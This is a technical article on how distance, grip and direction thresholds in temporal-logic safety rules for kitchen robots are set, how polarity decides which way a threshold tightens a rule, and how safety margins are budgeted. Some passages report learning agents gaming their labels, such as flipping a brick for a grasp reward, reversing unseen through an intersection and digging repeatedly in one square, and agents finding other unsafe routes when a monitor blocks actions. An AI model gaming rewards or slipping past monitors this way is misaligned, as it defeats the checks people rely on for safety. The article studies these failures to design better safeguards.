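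The robot tries some tasks and records where each skill worked and where it failed. The model then proposes predicates that might explain the difference, and a search keeps a small set that predicts the failures well. In one run of a coffee-making task, the robot began with 800 failed plans and had none after eight rounds, using 9 of 46 candidate predicates. Across five simulated environments, it solved nearly all the test tasks, about as many as with hand-designed predicates. A version without questions about images did worse, partly because it couldn't reliably tell from poses whether the jug was in the coffee machine.

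The published programs contain thresholds that the model chose, and these vary. In one environment, the gripper counts as open if the finger reading is above 0.5. In another, Gripping is false for any reading above 0 and EmptyGripper is false for any reading below 1, so at 0.3 the gripper would count as neither gripping nor empty. The simulated gripper may never produce that value, but a real one closed around a thick handle could, and the knife rule would then let it carry the knife up to someone. According to a comment in the test for a tilted jug, any rotation other than 0 counts as tilted, but the code uses a cut-off of 0.1. An engineer can find and correct these numbers, which is much harder with a neural network.

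Liang and colleagues also report cases where the model's vision was inadequate. It couldn't classify whether the jug was full, so they supplied that predicate themselves. In a task with some blocks too heavy to lift, it couldn't reliably distinguish wood from metal or white from black, and they eventually used red and green blocks. These were 2024 models, which had trouble with rendered scenes, and newer models would probably succeed.

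The same task has another problem that sharper vision wouldn't solve. One of the printed examples lets the robot pick up a block only if the block is black, because the heavy blocks in that environment were white. The test predicts success well in that environment but would fail on a heavy black block.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, combine several of these ideas. A language model proposes how each action affects a predicate, using +1 if the action makes it true, −1 if the action makes it false and 0 if nothing changes. For "holding", picking up would be +1, putting down −1 and pushing a box 0. The method then trains a neural classifier to match these changes across the demonstrations. If the proposal is wrong, the classifier can't fit it, and the language model receives the poor score and makes another proposal.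 The method makes its final selection with a planning test like that of Silver and colleagues.

The language model saves a great deal of searching, because with ten actions there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible patterns for each predicate. An earlier system, *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025), learned neural predicates without a list of candidates but had to search for the patterns itself. Wang and colleagues report learning three to four times faster than such methods, and success rates two to four times higher than methods that rely only on a language model's proposals. They tested seven sets of tasks, two of them on real robots, and about 20 demonstrations were enough for clearing and wiping a table.

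Their training method fits "holding" well, because the robot's own actions start and end it, but it is a poor fit for near(gripper, person). If someone leans across the counter while the arm is pushing a box, the person becomes near during an action marked 0, and a classifier that correctly detected this change would score worse than one that missed it.

When a model answers directly whether a gripper is near a person, its boundary presumably reflects how people use "near" in the text and pictures it learned from. When a search then selects among the model's tests, the boundary also depends on which skills succeeded. Someone could instead ask a language model to write code that computes the protective separation distance from the arm's speed, reaction time and braking. That would probably work, but the formula and the measurements would set the threshold, and the model would only write the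 code.

### Translating a sentence without settling its threshold

Language models can also turn a whole instruction into a formula. The system by Luo and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its centre-to-centre version of closeTo, translates English into the spatial language of Pek and colleagues. Writing such a formula in one line is error-prone because the model must track nested brackets while working out the meaning, so Luo and colleagues have it write a tree instead. For an instruction that a red block must stay above a blue one and touch a green one from step 5 to step 20, the tree has "always, from 5 to 20" at the top, "and" below it, and the two predicates at the ends of the branches. An ordinary program checks the tree and converts it into a formula, so the brackets are always correct.

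The difference is small for simple instructions, on which all three models that they trained got at least 94% right either way. It is large for deeply nested ones:

| Model | Formula written in one line | Tree first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, given five examples | 18.0% | 42.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), trained | 38.5% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3 (8 billion), trained | 48.9% | 70.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 (14 billion), trained | 58.7% | 73.0% |

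The middle-sized model with trees beat the largest one without them. Training with trees also took less data. With trees, 600 training pairs were enough to score 64.0% on the nested instructions, while 3,000 pairs without trees scored 52.7%. Separating meaning from notation helped consistently, though these models are already old and stronger ones may need less help with brackets.

Luo and colleagues generated their training data from logical formulas. Their program builds a random formula, fills in the predicates, and draws any tolerances from preset ranges. It then describes the formula in stock English, which a language model rephrases. The tolerance in closeTo is therefore a random draw, not a value based on a real robot, kitchen or injury. In the tree format they show, each leaf holds only the predicate's name and the objects it applies to, with no separate place for a tolerance.

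A model could thus translate the knife rule correctly without setting a threshold for "near". Luo and colleagues use their formulas to score a robot controller's proposed movements and reject those that break the rule. Someone has to set the tolerance before a rule about distance can be used this way.

### Why people still write numbers by hand

Hand-written tests remain common. In 2026, OmniGibson still used one for "inside" and VLALagBench used one for "on". The learning systems also depend on hand-written parts. Migimatsu and Bohg wrote the conditions for 172 kinds of action, while Silver et al. and Wang et al. assume that someone has supplied the predicates that define the goal.

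A further reason applies in industry, where the job often depends on the number itself. In one of the factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, a person standing 1.6 m from the robot would be too close under the old safety distance but far enough away under the one they proposed. Asking workers whether that person was "near" the robot wouldn't help to choose between the two distances. Assembly has the same problem on a smaller scale. Most people would say that a plug 2 mm to one side of its socket was "at" the socket, but it won't go in. An instruction for such work needs both a word for the relation and a figure for how exactly it must hold.

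A designer can still use learning for the parts of a predicate that are hard to write down. In the kitchen, a trained network could recognise that the object in the gripper is a knife and locate the person's hands. A line of code could then compare the distance between the knife and the hands with a threshold based on the arm's stopping distance. If the brakes wore down, an engineer could measure the stopping distance again and change the threshold without retraining the network.

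## How do the chosen boundaries change what a safety rule forbids?

A formula in LTL sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A robot produces trajectories, which are continuous movements through the state space, and the labelling function L turns each trajectory x into a trace L(x). A rule with the formula φ therefore forbids this set of trajectories:

{x : L(x) does not satisfy φ}

The set depends on L as much as on φ. Tumova and colleagues draw two trajectories on a floor plan for a robot that must always stay within range of a wifi router, and mark the range as a circle. One trajectory stays inside the circle and obeys the rule, while the other leaves it briefly and breaks the rule. A large enough radius would make both trajectories obey, and a small enough one would make both break the rule, without any change to the formula, G wifi.

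The knife rule, G(near(gripper, person) → ¬holding(knife)), contains two predicates and so depends on two boundaries. In the earlier example, the arm grips the knife from 0 to 11 s, and its wrist carries the knife's weight from 1 to 10 s. Someone walks slowly towards the gripper, comes within 1 m of it at 9.5 s and within 0.5 m at 10.5 s, and then stays there. The table shows the trace under four labelling functions. An n means near, an h means holding, and a new entry starts whenever the label changes.

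| "Near" begins at | Test for "holding" | Trace | Time in breach of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | grip force | {h}, {n, h}, {n} | 9.5 to 11 s |
| 1 m | wrist force | {}, {h}, {n, h}, {n} | 9.5 to 10 s |
| 0.5 m | grip force | {h}, {n, h}, {n} | 10.5 to 11 s |
| 0.5 m | wrist force | {}, {h}, {}, {n} | none |

The movement is the same in every row. In the last row, the arm has a knife clamped in its fingers half a metre from a person, and a monitor would correctly report no violation.

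### How much of a kitchen a threshold closes off

A kitchen 3 m wide and 4 m long has a floor of 12 m². If the person is a point in the middle of the room, the knife is another point, and "near" means within a distance r, the rule keeps the knife out of a disc of area πr² around the person. At 0.5 m the disc covers about 0.8 m², or 7% of the floor. Doubling the threshold to 1 m quadruples the area to 3.1 m², or 26% of the floor.

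The person may also move, so the last column of the table gives the area that the disc sweeps out as the person walks 2 m along the middle of the room. If the arm can't predict when the person will set off, it has to keep the knife out of that whole area to be sure of obeying the rule. Two of the thresholds are the protective separation distances calculated earlier for an arm moving at 0.5 and 1 m/s.

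| Threshold for "near" | Area closed, person standing still | Share of the floor | Area swept during the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.8 m² | 7% | 2.8 m² |
| 0.93 m | 2.7 m² | 23% | 6.4 m² |
| 1 m | 3.1 m² | 26% | 7.1 m² |
| 1.68 m | 8.5 m² | 71% | 11.9 m² |

At 1.68 m the walls cut off part of the disc, and the walk leaves only slivers in the four corners open.

These areas depend on which points the program measures between. If it treats the person as a disc with a radius of 25 cm and measures from the disc's edge, the closed areas for thresholds of 0.5 and 1 m grow to 1.8 and 4.9 m². If it measures from the gripper's fingers and ignores 20 cm of blade, a threshold of 0.5 m lets the tip come as close as 30 cm when the blade points at the person. The rule then keeps the tip out of only 0.3 m².

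The designer of an arm bolted to a counter should look at how much of the arm's reach the rule forbids, since the arm can't use most of the floor anyway. Suppose the arm stands at the middle of a wall and can move the knife as far as 0.8 m from its base. Seen from above, its reach is a half disc of about 1 m². If a person stands by the same wall, 1.2 m from the base, a threshold of 0.5 m forbids less than 2% of the half disc, and a threshold of 1 m forbids 27%. Doubling the threshold makes the disc around the person four times as large, but it makes the forbidden part of the arm's reach about seventeen times as large. If the person stands 2 m away, neither threshold forbids any of the arm's reach. A designer who tests a new threshold with a person standing in only one place could easily conclude that it makes no difference.

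### Whether a larger region tightens or loosens a rule

Enlarging "near" tightens the knife rule, but enlarging a predicate loosens other rules. The direction depends on the predicate's polarity, which is whether it occurs plain or negated once the formula is written with negation only in front of its atoms. To find the polarity, a designer rewrites the formula using these equivalences:

- a → b becomes ¬a ∨ b, where ∨ means "or".
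- ¬(a ∧ b) becomes ¬a ∨ ¬b, and ¬(a ∨ b) becomes ¬a ∧ ¬b.
- ¬G a becomes F ¬a, ¬F a becomes G ¬a, and ¬X a becomes X ¬a.
- ¬(a U b) becomes (¬a) R (¬b). The operator R, "release", requires its second part to stay true up to and including the moment when the first part becomes true, or for ever if that never happens.

The knife rule becomes G(¬near ∨ ¬holding), so both of its predicates are negated.

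After the rewriting, the only operators left above the atoms are "and", "or", G, F, X, U and R. None of these can turn from true to false when one of its parts becomes true at more moments. Enlarging a plain predicate makes it true at more moments, which loosens the rule. Every trajectory that obeyed the rule still obeys it, and others may now obey it too. Enlarging a negated predicate makes its negation true at fewer moments, which tightens the rule. Every trajectory that broke the rule still breaks it, and others may now break it too. Shrinking a predicate has the opposite effects.

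Now give the kitchen arm two more rules. It must move slowly if it is near the person, and it may release a cup only if it is near the person:

G(near → slow), which becomes G(¬near ∨ slow)

G(release → near), which becomes G(¬release ∨ near)

"Near" is negated in the speed rule but not in the cup rule. A large threshold, such as 93 cm, is cautious for the speed rule, but under the cup rule it lets the arm drop a cup 90 cm from the person's hand. A threshold of 5 cm ensures that the cup arrives, but lets the arm come within 5 cm of the person at full speed. With a compromise of 40 cm, the arm may still move too fast to stop in time, and may still drop the cup well short of the hand. Any change to the threshold that tightens one rule loosens the other, so no single value is cautious for a robot that must obey both, and the designer needs two predicates with different names.

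Polarity also explains some definitions that otherwise look arbitrary. In the rule that a drawer must never close while a hand is inside it, "inside" is negated, so the cautious test counts any overlap. In the rule by Huang and colleagues that a robot must not release an object until it is inside its container, "inside" is not negated, so the cautious test requires full enclosure. Likewise, "holding" should be defined broadly in a rule that a held knife must not come near anyone, and strictly in a rule that the arm may lift a pan of oil only while holding it.

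Looking for the word "not" in front of a predicate isn't enough to find its polarity. One of the household rules in *SENTINEL* forbids opening an oven that is on while the oven mitts are not occupied:

G((ON(oven) ∧ ¬OCCUPIED(mitts)) → ¬OPEN(oven))

Rewriting the rule without "if" gives G(¬ON(oven) ∨ OCCUPIED(mitts) ∨ ¬OPEN(oven)). Moving a predicate out of the "if" part negates it, so ON gains a negation and OCCUPIED, which was already negated, loses its own. A lax test for whether the mitts are in use would therefore loosen the rule, and a lax test for whether the oven is on would tighten it.

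The same collection of rules negates the spatial predicate ONTOP in one rule and uses it without negation in another. The first rule forbids putting anything sharp on top of something people sit on. The second requires a saucepan to be on top of the stove right after the stove comes on. If a programmer decides that an object on a second object is also on whatever supports the second object, a knife on a tray on a chair breaks the first rule, as it should. But a pan on a folded tea towel on the stove then wrongly satisfies the second.

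A predicate can also occur both negated and unnegated in one formula. If a warning light must be on exactly when someone is near, the rule is G(near ↔ light), which expands to G((¬near ∨ light) ∧ (¬light ∨ near)). Counting more positions as near then forbids some trajectories that were allowed and allows some that were forbidden.

The argument about polarity also assumes that the robot reads its labels at fixed moments. If a trace gets a new entry only when the label changes, moving a boundary can add or remove entries and so change which entry X refers to. Suppose the pan arrives in the entry right after the stove comes on, as the saucepan rule requires. If a larger threshold makes someone count as near in between, the trace gains an entry with the stove on and no pan, which breaks the rule even though the rule doesn't contain the predicate "near".

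### When "right of" means "not left of"

Some definitions contain a negation that doesn't show in the formula. In their language for robot tasks, Pek and colleagues define direction by projecting two objects onto an axis and comparing the intervals they cover. Object A is left of object B when the right-hand end of A's interval doesn't extend past the left-hand end of B's:

A leftOf B holds when max(A) ≤ min(B).

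They then define "right of" as the negation of "left of", so A is right of B whenever A isn't completely to the left of B.

Suppose an object counts as left of another if its right-hand end is to the left of the other's left-hand end, and as right of it otherwise. If a plate covers 10 to 36 cm and a fork lying on it covers 20 to 22 cm, neither is left of the other, so each counts as right of the other. The same happens for any two objects whose horizontal extents overlap. Even a fork that covers 8 to 11 cm, and so lies mostly to the left of the plate, counts as right of it.

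In the article's opening kitchen task, a robot has to put a fork to the right of a plate. The definition treats "right of" as the negation of "left of". Because "left of" requires the whole object to clear the other one, "right of" also holds when the two overlap. A robot could therefore achieve the goal F(fork rightOf plate) by leaving the fork in the middle of the plate. Similarly, a safety rule that a knife must always stay to the right of a person's hand would permit a blade lying across the fingers.

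The vertical relations work the same way. "Above" is the negation of "below", so a cup and a kettle side by side on a counter each count as above the other.

The language also has partial versions of these relations, which compare only the left-hand ends. A is partly left of B when min(A) ≤ min(B). If "right of" is the negation of this, min(A) > min(B), two objects can't each be right of the other, so the contradiction disappears. But a long tray would count as right of a plate if its left-hand end were 1 cm further right than the plate's. A designer could instead define "A is right of B" as "B is left of A". Overlapping objects are then neither left nor right of each other, which suits a rule that requires the knife to stay on one side of the hand. For a rule that the knife must never be to the right of the hand, the generous definition is safer, because counting more positions as "right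 of" makes the rule forbid more of them.

"Far from" is the negation of "close to" in this language. This is less troublesome, because closeness does not depend on the order of the objects. But it leaves no middle ground between close and far, and it can mislead someone working out a rule's polarity. In G(fast → farFrom(knife, person)), farFrom(knife, person) stands for ¬closeTo(knife, person), although no negation is visible. Increasing the distance at which objects count as close therefore tightens the rule. The designer has to expand every definition before judging polarity.

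Definitions built on these can go wrong in less obvious ways. Pek and colleagues define an object as moving to the right if its shape at the previous time step is left of its shape now. Since "left of" requires complete clearance, the object has to travel its entire width between two readings. A cup 8 cm wide, observed ten times a second, would have to move at 0.8 m/s or more to count as moving right. They say the same construction works for all their spatial relations. But if a programmer used it with "right of" to define moving left, a cup standing still would count as moving left, because its earlier shape isn't completely to the left of its present one, which is enough to satisfy "right of".

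### Behaviour that satisfies the label and misses the point

The areas calculated for the kitchen show where a knife may go, but a robot doesn't use all of the permitted space equally. A planner looking for the shortest path will often send the robot along the boundary. Suppose a wheeled robot carries a knife from 1.5 m on one side of a person to 1.5 m on the other. The direct route is 3 m long and passes through the person. If "near" begins at 0.5 m, the shortest permitted route is 3.17 m and follows the boundary for 34 cm. If it begins at 1 m, the route is 3.70 m and follows the boundary for almost 1.5 m. On every such trip the knife comes as close as the threshold permits, so the threshold has to be a distance that is acceptable routinely.

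A robot that learns by trial and error can satisfy a label in ways its designers didn't intend. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes training a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another, with partial rewards for intermediate steps. The first brick counted as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, on the reasoning that this was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". While designing the rewards, the researchers found an agent that earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because the program measured the height at the wrong point on the brick. In another version, an agent wouldn't stack the bricks, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward.

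The researchers noticed and corrected both problems, which is easier when a robot is visibly failing at its task. A faulty label in a safety rule can go unnoticed for longer, because the robot appears to be doing its job and the monitor reports no violations.

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) gives an example in which the label is wrong because the robot's view is limited. A simulated car must drive through an intersection, collect a package and drive back, without crossing on a red light. The car can only see forwards, so if it reverses through the intersection, the labelling function has to estimate whether the light was red. One common method sets each proposition to its more probable value. If the light is green more often than red, this method always labels the unseen crossing as legal. The car can then save time by reversing through without waiting, and its trace never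 contains a violation. In the experiments, agents trained with this method failed completely to learn the task.

A robot arm could exploit the knife rule in the same way. If a cupboard door blocks the arm's camera and people are usually elsewhere, the most probable label is "not near", so an arm rewarded for speed would gain by working where it can't see anyone. To prevent this, the labelling function should treat an unseen person as near, because the knife rule negates "near".

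Using probabilities instead of the most likely value doesn't necessarily help. In another example from *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, a household robot must make sure several chores are done in a kitchen it hasn't entered yet. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of having been done already. A method that treats the label at each step as independent calculates a 1 − (2/3)^t chance that the dishes have been clean at some point in t steps. After ten steps outside the kitchen, it gives a 98% chance that nobody needs to wash them. The true chance is still one in three, because dirty dishes stay dirty while the robot is elsewhere. In a related test, agents that were supposed to dig for gold usually exploited the same error by digging repeatedly in one square, which raised their calculated chance of having gold without producing any.

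The method that worked in these tests trained a network to estimate, from everything the robot had observed, how far the whole task had progressed, instead of adding up separate guesses about each label. It did about as well as an agent given the true labels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, develop the idea further and warn that treating repeated errors as independent can have dangerous results. For a safety rule, this suggests estimating the probability that the robot has already broken the rule, which a monitor can't reliably work out from one label at a time. However, the method needs the true outcomes during training.

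A shield can also satisfy a rule in a way nobody intended. One rule in *SENTINEL* forbids a lit candle from being within 0.5 m of anything flammable, which is how the rule defines "close". The language model GPT-5 planned 100 attempts at 20 tasks that involved moving a lit candle around a simulated bathroom, and none of the attempts was both successful and safe. The researchers then added a shield that put the candle out whenever the robot was carrying it and could see something flammable within a fixed radius. This satisfies the rule because the rule applies only to lit candles. It is a good solution for a robot that only has to deliver a candle, but, as the researchers point out, it would be useless if someone wanted the candle for light. The shield also failed in most of the 20 tasks, often because the towel or toilet paper was outside the robot's field of view.

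Some systems start checking a rule only when the robot proposes a particular action. *RoboSafe* (2025) uses a vision-language model to infer time-dependent requirements from an instruction, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on, and activates each requirement when the robot proposes the matching action. If the robot accidentally turned the stove on with its elbow while reaching for a pan, no proposed action would match, so the requirement would presumably stay inactive.

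Blocking dangerous actions more thoroughly may only push an agent toward other dangerous actions. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review a test of software agents that carry out transactions. In most of the settings tested, the agents completed less than one task in 20 correctly and without a violation, even when a monitor stopped 94% of their unsafe actions, because they turned to other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and its agents had no bodies, so the figures are weak evidence about robots in kitchens. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the setting. Enlarging the region that counts as "near" forbids some movements and gives the robot a reason to look for others, including any that the labels describe badly.

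### Where recent systems get their boundaries

Designers of safety systems mostly choose which propositions to use and leave the boundaries to something else, even though one would expect them to state and justify a threshold that matters this much.

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) pairs two language models. One chooses a robot's actions, and the other reviews completed attempts and writes LTL rules to prevent mistakes and wasted effort. On 100 simulated household tasks, the rules raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%. Some of the propositions in these rules come from a short, manually written list that describes the goal. A program adds the rest by recording the states and relations the simulator reports while the robot explores. If the robot is holding a rag, the program creates a proposition such as rag_in_hand. It also creates propositions for one object being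 inside, next to, on top of or under another.

The published list of these propositions gives their names and sources but no geometric tests or thresholds. It describes them as used in iGibson experiments, so "next to" presumably has Stanford's limit, which grows with the size of the objects. Any safety rule that used "next to" would then include that limit, even though nobody chose it for safety rules.

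Gokhale and colleagues regard propositions as a key design choice, but they are concerned with what the propositions can express. The most common failure in their household tasks involved problems such as putting four plates into four boxes with at least one plate in each. The propositions treat every plate and box as a separate individual, so a formula that covers all 24 solutions becomes very complicated, and a better threshold wouldn't simplify it.

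LogicGuard deletes a rule if the robot's attempts trigger it more than a fixed number of times, so that the robot doesn't get stuck. This makes sense for the rules in the experiments, which a language model wrote and which were mainly about efficiency. If a system treated the knife rule the same way, a larger distance threshold for "near" would at first make the rule stricter. But in a small kitchen, the arm would keep triggering the rule until the system deleted it, and the arm could then carry a knife anywhere.

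*SENTINEL* also assumes that the simulator supplies the labelling function. The researchers build propositions from the simulator's object data and from existing planning files, which list the actions and how each changes the scene. Two experts assigned objects to categories such as liquids, dangerous appliances and sophisticated electronics. Four experts wrote general rules about the categories, for example that no liquid may ever be next to sophisticated electronics, and a program fills in the objects present in each scene. People wrote and checked the rules with some care, but the rules use NEXT_TO without defining it.

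Most of the distances in the rules are symbols without values. For example, one rule keeps objects at least r_hazard from a heat source, and another lets the robot pick something up only within d_grasp. The exception is the 0.5 m for candles, which has no stated reason. That distance might be sensible for a towel beside a candle, but it is less safe for one hanging directly above the flame, because heat rises.

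These boundaries affect the results. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the tested language models on this measure, broke no rule in 67.3% of its simulated attempts. Because the candle rule negates "close", reducing the threshold for "close" to 0.3 m could only raise such a score or leave it unchanged, even with the robot moving exactly as before. The researchers also tested a language model as a judge of safety, and it missed nearly 83% of the unsafe attempts. They checked its answers against the formulas, so a judge that approved of a candle 45 cm from a towel would count as wrong with a threshold of 0.5 m and right with one of 0.4 m. Many of the misses were surely real, since the rules also covered hazards such as metal in a microwave, but part of the disagreement could be about where "close" begins.

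Newer systems differ in how they produce labels, but few say how to choose a boundary. *Logic-VLA* (2026), which uses signal temporal logic to direct a robot's learned controller, defines a predicate as a user-specified function. Its obstacle-avoidance example requires a distance of at least d_min, described only as "some clearance margin". Zoellner and colleagues train a predictor to estimate the likely outcomes of a proposed series of movements, and use continuous margins only for optional safety constraints. According to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), the Safety Guardrails system turns an instruction such as "avoid humans" into propositions about objects and zones. Someone still has to decide how large the zones are. *From Language to Logic* (2026) notes that earlier methods for keeping robots within signal temporal logic rules typically used fixed region labels,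 and proposes judging predicates from camera images instead.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) is an exception, because it calibrates its thresholds. Its predicates compare representations that a pre-trained network computes from camera images, so they don't measure distance in metres and nobody could guess a suitable cut-off. The paper tests two ways of setting the threshold from labelled examples. One picks the threshold with the best F1 score, which agreed best with the true labels overall. The other uses conformal calibration, which sets the threshold so that the predicate detects at least a chosen share of the true cases, such as 95%. This guarantee holds for any data distribution, as long as new cases resemble the examples, but the monitor raises more false alarms.

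Both methods take the true labels as given, so someone must already have decided which scenes count as near. The choice between them depends on whether "near" triggers a restriction or lifts one. For the knife rule, missing a person is the dangerous error, so the cautious threshold is the one that catches nearly every true case. For the rule about releasing a cup only near the person, the dangerous error is a false "near", and a threshold that accepts more false alarms leads to more dropped cups. A designer would therefore have to calibrate "near" separately for each rule.

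## How much safety margin should be added, and on which side?

A threshold sets where a predicate should change value if the robot knew every position exactly. But cameras misplace people by a few centimetres, labels arrive late, and robots don't follow their planned paths perfectly. A margin allows for these errors by moving the boundary before the robot plans or checks anything. The safe direction depends on the predicate's polarity, so one predicate may need two boundaries, one on each side of the original.

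### A separate region for each use of a predicate

In 2009, Fainekos, Girard and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, gave a general method for a robot that moves around a map. The rules are formulas about named regions, in a version of LTL for continuous time. The method changes the formula and the regions as follows:

1. Rewrite the formula so that negation occurs only in front of region names.
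2. Replace each plain name p with a new symbol p⁺, which stands for the region itself, and each negated name ¬p with a symbol p⁻, which stands for everywhere outside it. The formula now contains no negation but means the same as before.
3. Shrink the region of every new symbol by a distance δ.

The shrunken version of a region R, called its δ-contraction, is

C_δ(R) = {z : every point closer than δ to z lies in R}.

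Shrinking p⁺ moves the boundary of p inwards, and shrinking p⁻ moves it outwards, because p⁻ is the space outside p. So regions that the robot must reach contract, and regions that it must avoid expand. Suppose "near" begins at 1 m and δ is 20 cm. The knife rule then keeps the knife's planned path at least 1.2 m from the person, and the rule that a cup may be released only near the person restricts planned releases to within 80 cm.

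The theorem relates a planned path z to the path x that the robot actually takes. If z satisfies the formula under the shrunken regions, and x stays closer than δ to z at every moment, then x satisfies the formula under the original regions.

The proof works upwards from the symbols to the whole formula:

- **A single symbol.** If z is in the shrunken region at some moment, the whole ball of radius δ around z lies in the original region. Since x is in that ball, x is in the original region too.
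- **"And" and "or".** If the planned path satisfies both parts, or one of them, the real path satisfies the same parts by the previous steps.
- **"Until".** For z to satisfy a U b, there must be a moment when b holds, with a holding at every moment before it. By the previous steps, both are also true of x at the same moments.

The argument for R ("release") is similar, and G and F are special cases of R and U. The argument would fail for negation, because knowing that x satisfies p whenever z does gives no information about ¬p. The method therefore has to remove negation first.

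The theorem works in only one direction. If no path satisfies the formula under the shrunken regions, the robot might still be able to obey the original rule, but this method can't guarantee it.

The proof holds whatever the reason x and z differ, and δ can vary between symbols as long as each symbol's margin is at least as large as the error that affects it. This matters for the kitchen arm because "holding" may depend on force, which can't be measured in centimetres. If a grip force of 5 N or more counts as holding and the sensor can be wrong by 1 N, the knife rule should treat any reading above 4 N as holding.

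### How far a robot falls behind its plan

Fainekos and colleagues also derive a value for δ. Their planner uses a simple model of the robot, which can change its velocity instantly to anything up to a speed vmax. The real robot has to accelerate, by at most umax. They give a control law that keeps the real robot within

δ = 2·vmax

of the plan, provided that

(vmax / 2) × (1 + |1 − 1/α| + 2/√α) ≤ umax

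for some positive number α, which the designer chooses. In their example vmax is 0.5 and α is 100. The bracket comes to 2.19, so umax must be at least 0.5475. The theorem requires the real path to be strictly closer than δ, so they use a δ slightly above 2·vmax.

The 2 in this bound is in seconds, because it multiplies a speed to give a distance. On their 100-by-60-unit map, a margin of 1 unit hardly matters. In a kitchen, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would need a margin of 1 m, so "near" would have to begin at 2 m instead of 1 m.

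The bound reflects a real lag. On a long straight run at constant speed, their control law with α = 100 settles 1.98·vmax behind the plan, or 99 cm at 0.5 m/s. The robot stays on the planned path but reaches each point about two seconds late. This delay is harmless next to a table, but a person may have moved by then. A different controller could follow the plan more closely, which would allow a smaller δ.

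### The band that belongs to neither side

When a formula uses a proposition both plain and negated, shrinking both versions by δ leaves a band of width 2δ around the original boundary where neither holds. If "near" means within 1 m and δ is 20 cm, the robot can rely on neither "near" nor "not near" between 80 cm and 1.2 m.

The band is often harmless. In the main example from Fainekos and colleagues, the robot visits three regions in turn, then returns to its starting region while avoiding two of the three. One of those two has a ring around it where neither version holds. The robot can cross this ring on its way in and out because the formula doesn't require it to avoid the region until later.

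The band causes trouble when both versions matter at the same moment. For example, the earlier rule requires a warning light to be on exactly when someone is near. In the band, the light must be on because the robot can't rely on the person being far away, and it must be off because the robot can't rely on the person being near. No plan can satisfy both requirements, so the robot could never plan to approach anyone. This result is reasonable, since a robot that misjudges distances by up to 20 cm can't switch a light at exactly 1 m. The designer should loosen the rule, for example by requiring the light to be on within 1 m and off beyond 1.4 m. A robot that switches at a measured 1.2 m then satisfies the rule despite its errors.

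Shrinking can also remove a goal, because a goal narrower than 2δ has no point that is at least δ from every edge. For example, a parking space 50 cm wide shrinks to 10 cm when δ is 20 cm, and disappears when δ is more than 25 cm.

### An error budget

Fainekos and colleagues point out that a larger δ can also cover the robot's own size and bounded inaccuracies. To choose δ, a designer can list everything that could make the measured distance differ from the true one. For example, suppose a person is walking towards the wheeled robot that carries a knife, so that the gap closes at 2 m/s. The camera takes 10 pictures a second, and the software needs 50 milliseconds to turn a picture into a label.

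| Source of error | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Robot strays from its planned path | 2 cm |
| Error in the person's measured position | 5 cm |
| Error in the robot's measured position | 1 cm |
| Delay of 0.05 s at 2 m/s | 10 cm |
| Motion before the next picture, 0.1 s at 2 m/s | 20 cm |
| Total | 38 cm |

More than three quarters of the margin allows for movement over time rather than measurement error. Halving the error in the person's measured position would reduce the margin by 2.5 cm, while using a camera that takes 50 pictures a second would reduce it by 16 cm.

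The same 38 cm budget is too large for a rule that the robot may release a cup only within 10 cm of a person's hand, because here the margin has to be subtracted from the limit. If the person holds still and the gripper approaches at 0.1 m/s, the delay adds 0.5 cm and the gap between pictures adds 1 cm. The total falls to 9.5 cm, so the robot could plan a release only within 5 mm of the hand's estimated position. It would be better to measure the hand's position more accurately, or to wait until the robot senses the person taking the cup.

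### What happens between samples

If a camera takes 10 pictures a second, a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm between pictures, so it can cross a forbidden strip 15 cm wide without appearing inside it in any picture. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, note that checking an "always" rule only at sampled moments can't guarantee safety along the whole path. For an "eventually" rule, sampled checking is too strict. A robot that passes through its goal between two samples has satisfied the rule, but the program doesn't count it, and a planner may take a worse route just to put a sample inside the goal.

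A margin can make up for the moments between samples. *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) shows, for a temporal logic with time limits, that if the samples satisfy a rule by a large enough margin and the motion meets certain conditions, the continuous motion satisfies the rule too.

The margin needed depends on whether the next sample is already available. A program that checks a recording has the hand's position at both ends of each gap between samples. If the hand was outside a region at both ends, any entry and exit had to fit within 20 cm of travel, so the hand went at most 10 cm deep and a 10 cm margin is enough. A shield working live has only the latest sample, so it needs the full 20 cm.

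Filling the gaps between samples with straight lines or constant values means guessing at motion that nobody observed. *Temporal Logic Robustness for General Signal Classes* notes that current systems typically use one of these two methods, and shows that the choice of interpolation method can decide whether control succeeds or ends in a crash.

A planner can avoid the problem for the robot's own motion. Uzun and Açıkmeşe describe planners that add up violations continuously along the path, so even a brief entry into a forbidden region counts, and they extend the approach to "eventually" and "until" conditions. But such a planner cannot track what a person did between two pictures, so the live allowance for the person is still needed.

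### Adding worst cases or combining errors

Adding the five allowances assumes that every error is at its worst at the same time and in the same direction. This rarely happens with independent random errors, so engineers often combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For the first three allowances in the budget, this gives √(2² + 5² + 1²) = 5.5 cm instead of 8 cm.

The last two allowances, delay and sampling, should be added in full rather than combined under the square root. When someone approaches at 2 m/s, every label is 10 cm out of date, and the unseen motion reaches 20 cm just before each new picture. Putting all five allowances under the square root would give 23 cm, less than the 30 cm that delay and sampling alone require. A camera mounted slightly askew causes a similar problem, because it shifts every measurement the same way. With delay and sampling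 added in full, the total is 35.5 cm, only 2.5 cm less than the worst-case sum.

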